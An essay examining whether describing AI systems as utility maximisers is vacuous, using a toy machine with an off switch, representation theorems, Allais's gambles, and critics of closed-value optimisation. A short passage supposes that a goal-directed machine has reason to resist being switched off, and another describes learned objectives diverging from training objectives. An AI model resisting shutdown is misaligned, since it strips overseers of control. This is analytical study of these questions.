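# The vacuity of utility representation and the critique of AI as optimisation

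## What does it mean to call an AI an optimiser, and who objects?

To optimise is to look for the option that scores highest on some measure. In much of the theory of artificial intelligence, an intelligent system is one that chooses its actions this way. The mathematics comes from decision theory and economics, where a *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of such a function. AI theorists adopted this picture of the rational agent, and so did some of the writers who first argued that advanced AI could be dangerous.

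Critics object that describing an AI as an optimiser gets values wrong, because it assumes a closed set of things that can matter, settled before anybody acts. Defenders often reply that any behaviour the critics offer as a counterexample also maximises some utility function. This reply has a mathematical basis, but we may learn nothing about a behaviour from a description that fits every possible behaviour.

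### A machine with an off switch

The terms of the dispute come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The system, called an agent, takes an action, observes how its environment responds, and acts again.

The machine acts twice. First it either stays on or allows its operators to shut it down. Then it outputs a, b or c. If it is on, a leads to outcome A, b to B and c to C. Shutting it down here means disconnecting it from the outside world, so it still outputs a letter, but the letter has no effect and the outcome is D.

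| First action | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| stay on | a | A |
| stay on | b | B |
| stay on | c | C |
| allow shutdown | a | D |
| allow shutdown | b | D |
| allow shutdown | c | D |

A *history* is the complete sequence of an agent's actions and observations. Each row of the table is one history. (The machine also observes whether it is on or off, but here its first action determines which.) So there are six histories and four outcomes.

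A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation it could meet. "Stay on; if on, output a; if off, output c" is a policy for this machine, even though an onlooker would never see the machine follow the last instruction. The machine has two options for the first action, three for the letter when on and three for the letter when off, which makes eighteen policies. Three different policies produce each history, so an onlooker cannot tell from a single run which of the three the machine is following.

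The *outcome space* is the list of distinct things that a utility function can assign different values to. Somebody has to choose this list, and a good part of the dispute depends on the choice. If the list is A, B, C and D, the function assigns one number to each, so the three histories that end in shutdown must share a number. If the list is the six histories themselves, the function can rank "off, then b" above "off, then c", although the world ends up the same either way.

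If, on the shorter list, A is worth 3, B 2, C 1 and D 0, the machine's best option is to stay on and output a. If D is worth 4 instead, its best option is to allow shutdown, and the three letters are then equally good. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the action's *expected utility*. If, with the original numbers, the letter a produces A only four times in ten and C otherwise, its expected utility is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The letter b is then the better choice, because it is certain to produce B, which is worth 2.

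A *reward function* gives the agent a number at each step, and what counts is the sum. Practitioners usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one. Say the engineers award 0.5 for staying on and then 1 for bringing about A, with a discount factor of 0.9. "On, then a" earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, "on, then b" earns 0.5, and shutdown earns nothing. Leaving the discount aside, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy π that maximises

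$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible chance outcomes. Adding up rewards like this always produces a utility function over histories. But a reward function that depends only on the latest step can represent a utility function over histories only under extra conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out.

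### What the word "optimiser" can mean

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define". People who argue about whether AI is optimisation often mean different things by the word. Three versions of the little machine show the differences. All three always stay on and output *a*.

The first is the wired machine, which an engineer soldered together so that it could do nothing else. The trained machine started with random settings, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusted them to raise the reward until the machine reliably stayed on and produced a. The planning machine contains a number for each of A, B, C and D and a model of which actions lead where. On every run it works through its options and takes the one with the highest number.

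People sometimes call an AI an optimiser because optimisation produced it. In that sense, practically every modern AI system is an optimiser. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, think this is a poor use of the word. They distinguish what a system "is optimized to do", its purpose, from what it optimises for, its goal, if it has one. Their example is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very well because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. They say much the same of neural networks that classify images. Training reduced the networks' error rate, but the networks generally do no optimising of their own.

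Hubinger and his co-authors reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Only the planning machine is an optimiser in this sense. The label depends on the mechanism, so a system whose behaviour looks purposeful may not be an optimiser. The mechanism affects behaviour when circumstances change. If someone swaps two cables so that b now leads to A, and updates the planner's model to match, the planning machine switches to b. The wired machine keeps producing a, and so does the trained one until somebody retrains it.

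Training can also produce a network that searches through plans, if doing so earns high reward. There are then two objectives, the one the engineers trained on and the one the network uses in its search, and they may differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects.

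A system can also be an optimiser in a much weaker sense, if some utility function fits its behaviour. The function that assigns 3 to A and 0 to D fits all three machines, although nobody wrote a 3 into the wired one. Such a function is a *utility representation*, a utility function under which the observed behaviour counts as the best available, whether or not the function helped produce it. Hubinger and colleagues have a related notion, the "behavioral objective", which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour. They write that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have one, and a bottle cap does perfectly achieve the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

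### How the argument goes

Defenders of the optimisation picture hold that intelligence is optimisation, a claim whose history Bowling and colleagues trace. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Together, these ideas imply that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Silver and colleagues went further in 2021, suggesting that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues raise the possibility that any artificial system able to achieve all that we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward "at least implicitly".

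*Culture in the Code* (2026), which critiques AI's hidden assumptions in the language of anthropology, objects that optimisation assumes a closed set of values. It argues that treating values as targets that someone can formalise and then maximise shuts out the openness that keeps them alive. *Subjective functions* (2025) dissents more mildly. It keeps objective functions at the centre of learning but suggests that searching for a single one may be a mistake, because the ability to make up new ones may be a distinctive feature of human-like intelligence.

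The critic might imagine a woman operating the little machine who has no view on whether A is better than B. She keeps the machine on, starts to think about the two, comes to care about something in B that had never occurred to her before, and presses b. The critic could then ask what function she was maximising when she sat down, before she cared about that aspect of B.

The defender's answer, the *redescription reply*, is that the agent in the critic's counterexample is a maximiser like everyone else. She pressed b, so the defender gives B the highest number, and the agent's behaviour maximises that number. If she changes her mind next week and presses a, the defender assigns numbers to whole histories instead and gives the highest to the history in which she changes her mind.

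A third person, with no stake in the quarrel, asks what the woman would have had to do for the defender to be wrong. If she had pressed c, the defender would have given C the highest number, and if she had let the machine shut down, D would have received it. The recipe works for every row of the table, and the defender could have promised that it would before she touched the controls. The research group AI Impacts makes the general point in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. The *vacuity objection* is that a claim true of every behaviour gives no information about any of them. Some writers on objective functions exclude such constructions at the outset. A footnote in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*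 (2020) mentions the function that assigns 1 to what actually happens and 0 to everything else, but dismisses it as not "optimizable" in any useful sense.

### The dilemma

The defender can keep the weak form of the claim, the *representational claim* that some utility function fits whatever the system does. This holds for the woman, all three machines and the bottle cap, and it makes "AI is an optimiser" trivially true.

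The defender can instead make a *substantive claim* that the system pursues a particular kind of goal. The system's behaviour or workings could show such a claim to be false. One example is "The machine's goal is A", and there is evidence against it the first time a working machine has the choice and outputs b. A looser claim is that the machine's preferences depend only on which of the four outcomes comes about and are the same on every run. That is false if the machine brings about A on Monday and C on Tuesday with nothing else changed, unless it ranks the two equally.

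Claims of this sort are informative about the system, but each rests on assumptions that the defender has to state and defend. The utility function may assign numbers only to outcomes, or to entire histories. The ranking may have to cover every pair of options and stay fixed while the agent acts. Perhaps it must also exist somewhere inside the system and guide what the system does. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function cannot express goals that involve incomparable options or values without a common scale. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the problem of incomparable options. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana is indifferent, which is a kind of preference, but someone who cannot say how justice compares with mercy may have no preference at all, and a utility function cannot represent that.

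So "AI is an optimiser" is either trivially true or dependent on further assumptions. If the defender means only that some utility function fits the behaviour, then a value the woman discovers halfway through gets its number afterwards like any other, and one may wonder whether this addresses the critic's complaint at all. If the defender means more, the further assumptions may include the ones the critic called closed.

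The other question concerns the arguments for AI risk. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales describes a simple argument that we should expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform cognitive tasks of all kinds at a high level, to behave as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument rests on *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be led into avoidable losses. Some conclude from this that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A machine directed at A, B or C has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off. But a machine that lets them switch it off, and then outputs a b that has no effect, is also maximising some utility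 function. What reason is there to expect a machine that resists, beyond the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour?

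## Why can any behaviour be described as maximising utility, and when does that stop being true?

The defender who gave the highest number to whatever the woman did had to wait until she had done it. A policy already lists what the agent would do in every situation, so anyone can use it to construct a utility function that the policy maximises. This method works for every policy that involves no randomness. It can fail when we fix a shorter list of outcomes and look at how the agent chooses among them as the available options change.

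### From a policy to a utility function

Suppose the machine with the off switch follows the policy "allow shutdown; if off, output b; if on, output a". Go through a history one action at a time, comparing each action with the one the policy prescribes at that point. Then define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the policy prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

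Of the six histories, only "off, then b" scores 1. The machine produces that history, so no other policy can do better. The same would be true if the machine also received unpredictable observations. For each way the observations could turn out, one history would score 1, and the machine would be certain to produce one of these histories, so its expected utility would be 1 whatever probabilities anyone gave to the observations.

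This function has a gap, though. Say the machine stays on after all, because of some fault. Every history it can still reach scores 0, so the three letters are equally good, and the function no longer favours a, which is what the policy prescribes for a machine that is on. To close the gap, award a point for each matching action instead of a single point for a perfect record, and discount the later points:

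$$U(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, m_t(h)$$

Here $m_t(h)$ is 1 if the action at step t matches the policy and 0 otherwise, T is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the six histories have the following scores.

| History | All-or-nothing score | Point for each match |
|---|---|---|
| on, then a | 0 | 0.9 |
| on, then b | 0 | 0 |
| on, then c | 0 | 0 |
| off, then a | 0 | 1 |
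| off, then b | 1 | 1.9 |
| off, then c | 0 | 1 |

The machine now earns 0.9 for a if it has stayed on, and nothing for b or c. If it has allowed shutdown, it already has one point and earns another 0.9 for b. Two other policies also produce "off, then b" and score 1.9, but they prescribe b or c for a machine that is on, where a would earn more. Of the eighteen policies, only the original prescribes the best choice at the start and in both situations that can follow.

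The same argument holds for longer histories. After any history, an agent that follows the policy collects every remaining point. An agent that departs from it loses a point at that step and cannot recover it later, because a match already earns the most available at every step. The policy is therefore the unique best choice after every history, whatever the agent believes about its environment. The discount is needed only if the agent runs forever, to keep the total finite (at most 10 when γ = 0.9).

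Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses nearly the same function in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), with one undiscounted point per step. Shah applies it to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility, though it is hard to see either as wanting anything.

Filling in the table above requires already knowing the policy. The utility function contains a complete copy of the behaviour it fits, so it cannot help anyone predict what the machine will do next.

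### Constant functions and coin tosses

An even simpler function gives every history the same number. All eighteen policies are then optimal, whereas the point-per-match function makes only one optimal. If the defender claims only that a behaviour is among the best under some utility function, the constant function proves the claim, whatever the behaviour is.

A utility function over histories can make a policy that involves chance a best choice, but never the only one. Suppose the machine, when on, outputs a and b with equal probability. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × u(on, a) + 0.5 × u(on, b). If the two histories are worth 3 and 2, this comes to 2.5, and the machine would do better by always choosing a. Because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it, randomising is optimal only if a and b are equally good and c is no better. In that case, always choosing a does just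 as well, and so does any other mix of the two, such as choosing a nine times in ten and b otherwise.

This limit doesn't apply to some behaviour that looks random. In one of Shah's examples, somebody generates an agent's policy by randomly picking an action for every history. The agent then follows that policy without further chance, so the recipe applies. It also applies if the machine tosses a coin, observes the result, and outputs a on heads and b on tails. The toss is then an observation in the history, so this rule is an ordinary policy. The pattern of outputs is the same as before, but the histories are now more detailed.

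### How the claim entered AI writing

The construction seems to have entered AI theory as an obstacle to a proof. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, contrasted agents that maximise a reward from their environment with agents he called O-maximizers, which apply a utility function to their whole history of interaction. He had argued that extremely intelligent reward maximisers would behave badly, and he wanted to show that O-maximizers have some characteristic behaviour too. A draft of the paper explains that he could not, because the all-or-nothing function above makes any agent an O-maximizer. A later version appears to omit the passage.

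The draft was online by 25 April 2011, when Welch and Tyler (2011) argued about it in a newsgroup. Tim Tyler, who wrote often about machine intelligence, was much more enthusiastic about the general result than Dewey had been. He maintained in online discussions that any computable agent has a utility function, including a robot vacuum cleaner and a thermostat. The function takes in what the agent senses, computes what the agent would do, and ranks that action first. Opponents called this the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. They objected that the supposed maximiser must compute the agent's action before it can assign it a utility of 1, so the utility plays no part in the choice. Tyler answered that the resulting agent is still a utility maximiser and does exactly what the original would do in the same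 environment.

Both sides were partly right. The maximiser reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly, but only because it contains the agent or an equivalent program.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) starts from preferences rather than behaviour. It treats histories as outcomes because an agent's only information about an outcome is its history of actions and observations exchanged with the environment. If preferences over histories are complete (for any two, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (an agent that likes L at least as much as K, and M at least as much as L, likes M at least as much as K), then some utility function expresses them. Hibbard omits the proof, which is short. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, all the finite histories can be put in a numbered list. The first history gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4,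 the third 1/8 and so on, and a history's utility is the total weight of all the histories the agent likes less. A preferred history always gets a higher utility, because its total includes everything in the other's total plus the other history's own weight.

As Shah points out, when the world is deterministic, the main condition left in Hibbard's result is transitivity, which is easy to satisfy if no observation can conflict with another. The result's two conditions make it look less empty than Dewey's, but they restrict little in that case.

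### Fixed outcomes and several menus

A conflict can arise only if the same outcomes come up more than once. If the machine stays on and the engineers disable one letter at a time, it chooses between A and B, then B and C, then A and C. Each choice can go two ways, so there are eight possible patterns. A utility function that assigns one number to each of A, B and C, with no ties, puts them in one of six orders, and each order produces a different pattern. So six of the eight patterns fit a ranking and two do not.

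With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which allow 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of choice but only n! rankings. As n grows, the share of patterns that match a ranking shrinks rapidly.

| Options | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |

With ten options, about one in ten million of the possible patterns of choice across all 45 pairs fits a ranking. A machine that chose at random from each pair would have only that chance of fitting one. The claim that a machine ranks the ten outcomes therefore rules out almost every way it could choose.

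The count assumes that the machine strictly prefers whatever it picks, rather than being indifferent between the options. Without that assumption, a constant utility function would fit all eight patterns. An onlooker cannot tell from a single choice whether the preference is strict. The engineers could attach a small penalty to A and check whether the machine still picks it, but that test assumes that the machine prefers to avoid the penalty.

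The two patterns that fail are cycles. In one, the machine chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A; the other runs the opposite way. For the first, a utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), making u(A) greater than itself. If all three letters worked at once, such a machine would have no favourite, since it prefers another outcome to each of them.

The defender can still rescue the maximiser by counting "A when C was on offer" as a separate outcome from "A when B was on offer". There are now four outcomes, and these numbers fit all three choices:

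| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| A when B was on offer | 3 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 1 |
| A when C was on offer | 0 |

The machine takes A over B (utility 3 against 2), B over C (2 against 1) and C over A (1 against 0). A has two utilities because we count it as one outcome when the alternative is B and a different outcome when the alternative is C. Splitting A in this way doesn't change what the machine does. Similarly, if an agent chooses A on Monday and C on Tuesday, we can remove the conflict by putting a date on each outcome. If a defender of the claim that an agent maximises utility may split outcomes whenever choices conflict, no set of choices can refute the claim.

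### Allais's gambles

Choices under risk can also show that an agent is not maximising expected utility, because two gambles may contain the same prizes with different probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds two conditions. One is continuity, which requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good. The other is independence, which requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

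In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles for which many people's choices violate independence. The usual dollar version uses a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
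| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because gamble 1 guarantees a million. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, since the chance of winning is only slightly smaller and the prize is five times as large. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gamble 1 as in gamble 2, and the same in gamble 3 as in gamble 4. Without those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4.

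Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Choosing gamble 1 over gamble 2 requires

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

which simplifies to 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). Choosing gamble 4 over gamble 3 requires

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

which simplifies to 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1), the exact opposite. No assignment of numbers to the three prizes fits both choices.

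Splitting one outcome into two again makes the choices fit expected utility theory. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing gamble 2 gets nothing and knows that they turned down a guaranteed million. We can count this as a fourth outcome with a utility of −10, and give ordinary nothing a utility of 0, a million 1 and five million 1.5. Gamble 1 is then worth 1 and gamble 2 is worth 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.94. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 and gamble 4 is worth 0.15, so a person who makes Allais's choices now maximises expected utility.

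Another approach keeps the three prizes and changes the rule for combining them. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts from the utility of the worst prize and adds each improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability. With the same utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.985, which is less than gamble 1's value of 1. Gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015, which is more than gamble 3's value of 0.11² = 0.0121. The rule yields both of Allais's choices without splitting any prize. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that people who choose this way are rational and that expected utility theory cannot capture their preferences. Richard Pettigrew argues that it can, provided the descriptions of outcomes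 include enough about the risks people took to reach them. Part of their disagreement is about what belongs in an outcome, and people's choices alone cannot settle that.

### When is it fair to split an outcome?

Splitting one option into two sometimes seems obviously right. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest facing a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple but takes nothing, out of politeness. Had there been a second apple, she would have taken this one. Her choices break a standard consistency condition, which requires the best option on a menu to remain the best when some of the others are removed. No ranking of "nothing" and "this apple" fits both choices.

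Yet her behaviour makes sense, because it is rude to take the last apple but not to take one of two. She is an ordinary maximiser if taking an apple that leaves one for somebody else has a utility of 2, taking nothing has 1 and taking the last apple has 0. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as what the person is trying to do or which manners she observes.

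In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have gone would be cowardly. This is the machine's cycle, with home as A, Rome as B and mountaineering as C. Maurice can defend himself by distinguishing staying at home from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Broome saw that if everybody may make such distinctions at will, nobody can ever have intransitive preferences, and the requirement of transitivity is empty. He proposed a limit, that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies a preference between them.

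Sen's guest passes this test easily. Maurice passes if the shame of cowardice is a good reason to care about what he turned down, and Allais's choosers pass if it is reasonable to dread the regret of losing a certain million. People disagree about both. It is hard to think of any justification for the little machine's distinctions. "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" leave the world in the same state, and so do "off, then b" and "off, then c". Broome's rule counts each pair as a single outcome unless somebody can explain why the difference is worth caring about.

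Broome's rule restores content to the claim that an agent maximises utility, but it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about. It may also be the wrong rule for an engineer. Broome was asking what rationality requires of people, while an engineer wants to predict a machine. A machine could have a real and stable tendency to favour b after shutdown, however pointless that would be. An engineer might therefore find it more useful to restrict utility functions to simple ones than to justified ones.

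Using whole histories as outcomes amounts to splitting every outcome in advance. Hibbard notices that this affects independence, because the action is part of the history and so two different actions can never lead to the same outcome. In the Allais case, "chose gamble 1, drew ticket 50, got a million" and "chose gamble 2, drew ticket 50, got a million" are different outcomes, so the table no longer has a shared column and independence no longer connects the two pairs of gambles. Hibbard finds that such an agent could violate independence and still decide what to do, although its decisions might shift in odd ways as its probabilities changed.

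The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related problem for arguments that use a series of decisions to show that an agent is inconsistent. Those arguments need the same outcome to appear at several points in the series. But outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about, and if it cares about which choices it has made, the same outcome may not be able to appear twice. The split version of the machine's cycle has this problem too. "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" can never be the two options in a single choice, so no choice between two options could test whether the machine really ranks the first outcome three places above the second.

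So the assumptions that give "it maximises utility" its content are mostly in the outcome space. With A, B and C as the outcomes, the defender is assuming that the machine does not care which other letters worked, what day it is or how it got there. That is a claim about the machine's values, and it may be wrong. With histories as the outcomes, the defender assumes almost nothing and cannot be wrong. Hibbard makes use of this freedom when he argues that utility functions can express rule-based ethics, by scoring each history according to how many rules the agent broke and how serious they were. That works because the history records the agent's actions as well as their results. Shah thinks that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has more to offer when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time. But he adds that snapshots leave out some of what people care about, and that there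 is no reason to assume an AI's utility function would depend only on them. (Reward functions that see only the current state are similarly restrictive.)

### Does it help to know what the agent would have done?

Later, discussing his post, Shah agreed with a critic that the claim that a system maximises expected utility is no longer vacuous if one knows its counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would have done in circumstances that did not arise. This is puzzling, because his construction starts from the agent's entire policy, which already includes its counterfactual behaviour. The point-per-match function fitted even what the machine would do if it were on, although the machine always allows shutdown.

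A small change to the machine shows when Shah's remark about counterfactual knowledge is true. Suppose the machine stays on and, before each choice, sees a panel that lights up two of the three letters, the only two that work. A policy now specifies which lit letter the machine outputs for each of the three possible pairs, so there are eight policies, the same eight patterns as before. If the outcomes are A, B and C, six of the policies fit a strict ranking and the two cycles do not. Someone who has seen the machine choose from only two of the pairs cannot refute the claim that it follows a ranking, because any two of its choices fit some ranking. The third choice can refute the claim, even if the third pair never lights up and we learn the choice by reading the machine's program.

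If the outcomes are histories, each of the eight policies maximises some utility function, including the cyclic ones. The machine observes the panel, so the panel is part of the history, and choosing A when the panel shows A and C is a different outcome from choosing A when it shows A and B. The remark therefore holds only when outcomes are coarser than histories.

Even that is not quite enough. In the original machine, with A, B, C and D as the outcomes, each of the eighteen policies is a best choice under some utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes equally. If the machine allows shutdown but would output b if it were on, the function can rank D first, B second, and A and C below them. If it stays on and outputs c, the function can rank C first. The letter it would output after shutdown doesn't constrain the utilities, because all three letters then lead to D. We could know everything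 this machine would do and still be unable to refute the claim that it maximises utility, because its situations, unlike the panel's, never offer the same outcomes in combinations that could conflict.

Shah's critic had in mind richer cases, such as the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in search of food and has to use limited resources efficiently. If the outcomes are amounts of food found and energy spent, the claim that the bacterium does well by that measure could turn out to be false, and its failures might reveal something about the bacterium or the pressures under which it evolved. Shah agreed that for a particular system it is often easy to see what counts as a limited resource, and that the theorems then have content. He was objecting to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent, and so never say what the outcomes are.

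## What do critics mean when they say that optimisation assumes a closed set of values?

Critics could have several reasons for refusing to call the woman who pressed b an optimiser. When she sat down, the aspect of B that later moved her was not among the things she thought could matter. She had no ranking of A and B, and her values changed because of what she was doing.

Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as choosing an object x from a set M such that

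$$f(x) \ge f(m) \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

M is a model that contains all the objects under consideration, and f is a total order, which means that it compares every pair of them. An optimiser in this sense needs a complete list of objects and a complete ranking of them, and neither can change while it chooses. The *closed-values critique* can be an objection to any of these requirements. Sorting the arguments by requirement imposes distinctions that most critics do not make.

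Some of the critics' claims are about people, some are about the AI systems of their day, and some are about every AI that anyone could build. For example, an argument that people have no complete ranking of their values leaves open whether a machine could have one.

### The list of what can matter

The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices. In 1954 he illustrated his theory with the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has one left, which may be rotten.

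| Action | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Once the cook has this table, a probability and some utilities, she can choose by arithmetic. Savage called a simplified problem like this a *small world*. He thought people have to work with small worlds because nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possible state of the world. But he had no general rule for picking a good one, and suspected that it took judgement and experience. The table leaves out the possibility that a guest is allergic to eggs or that the kitchen smells of gas, and a cook who noticed either would want a different table.

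In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use Savage's distinction to argue that machines are limited in a basic way, because no algorithm can work out which features of its surroundings are relevant. They hold that all organisms can do this, including bacteria. Organisms have to do it before they can reason about a problem, because they live in a *large world*, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems come well defined. An algorithm operates inside a formal system that someone defined beforehand, so it can deal only with problems that the system's rules already contain, explicitly or implicitly.

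Jaeger and colleagues also explain why organisms are different. An organism constantly manufactures and repairs itself, and things matter to it because they help or threaten this process. Its goals affect its actions, its actions affect its opportunities, and its opportunities affect its goals. Each partly makes the others what they are, and Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can completely capture the process. If they are right, this limit applies to every AI that runs as a program, however powerful.

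The claim that algorithms cannot go beyond their rules depends heavily on what counts as "implicitly" contained in those rules. A programming language has a fixed set of symbols, but people can use it to represent things its designers never thought of. Likewise, nobody gave large language models (LLMs), networks trained to predict text, a list of the concepts they should use. If everything such a network learns counts as implicit in its rules, the claim about algorithms becomes as hard to refute as the claim that everyone maximises something.

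Jaeger and colleagues also distinguish between simulating a process and being an instance of it, and they accept that algorithms can mimic parts of what organisms do. The distinction may matter a great deal for consciousness, which is one of their subjects. For predicting how a machine will behave, it matters only if the imitation fails somewhere, and we would then want to know where.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that an intelligent agent has to pick out what is relevant, and draws on some of the same work, but thinks that LLMs can do this. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000^500, or 10^2000, different forms, far too many for any computer to evaluate. An LLM instead gives more weight to the parts of the conversation that bear most on the next word, and continues in a way that its training on human writing makes likely.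 On this view, LLMs got their ability to pick out what is relevant from the people who wrote the training text. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that those people were the ones who worked out what was relevant. That seems fair, but they would then be conceding that machines can pick out what is relevant, and disputing only where the ability came from.

In 2023 Yagmur Denizhan, an engineer who works on the control of chaotic systems, defined intelligence as activity at the border between what an agent has modelled and what it has not. Malaspina (2024) explains in *Invention and Metamorphosis* that Denizhan distinguishes two modes of cognition. Mode A is routine work within a fixed model, while mode B expands the model by adding new categories, which Denizhan calls "ontological expansion". A cook who works out the best row of the table is in mode A, but realising that the table needs another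 column takes mode B. Denizhan thinks that what people call artificial intelligence works only in mode A and would be better named "automated optimization".

Malaspina connects mode B with the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who compared invention to metamorphosis. A larva's organisation dissolves before the butterfly's takes shape, and Simondon thought an inventor's mental images likewise lose their old organising principle before they gain a new one. Malaspina says that, at the time of writing, machine learning systems cannot throw out the model that organises them and recast it. They adjust only the parameters that their designers gave them. Even evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and recombine large populations of candidate solutions, score them by a fitness measure that somebody programmed.

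Malaspina's answer covers the machines of 2024, whereas Denizhan argues that nobody can artificially imitate natural intelligence at all. Both infer fixed categories from fixed parameters, but this inference is open to doubt. Designers decide how many parameters a network has, but training determines what the parameters represent. The critics have a better case after training, because the parameters then usually stay frozen. The computer scientist and philosopher Christina Lu, whom Malaspina discusses, calls this "ontological stasis".

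Machines have made progress since Malaspina wrote. Heylighen mentions impressive recent results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures, but classes this kind of mathematics as a closed world. We can't conclude much about mode B from these results, because a system could prove theorems without ever questioning what counts as a proof.

Open-ended research is a better test. Heylighen cites 2026 work by Kirgis and colleagues as an early sign that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. This fits Malaspina's view that machines are weak in mode B. But the evidence is preliminary, and agents that do worse than people at this research may still be able to do it.

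Carissimo and Korecki make the more modest claim that any model of a social system leaves out things that affect it, because such systems are open. They add that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to work through every step. Anyone optimising a model of such a system has to stop at some step, and the option that looked best may turn out badly because of something that happens later.

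Carissimo and Korecki also cite Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argue that pursuing an ambitious objective directly tends to lead to dead ends. For example, if engineers score a robot by how far it travels, falling on its face counts as progress but bending its legs does not, even though the robot has to learn to bend them before it can walk.

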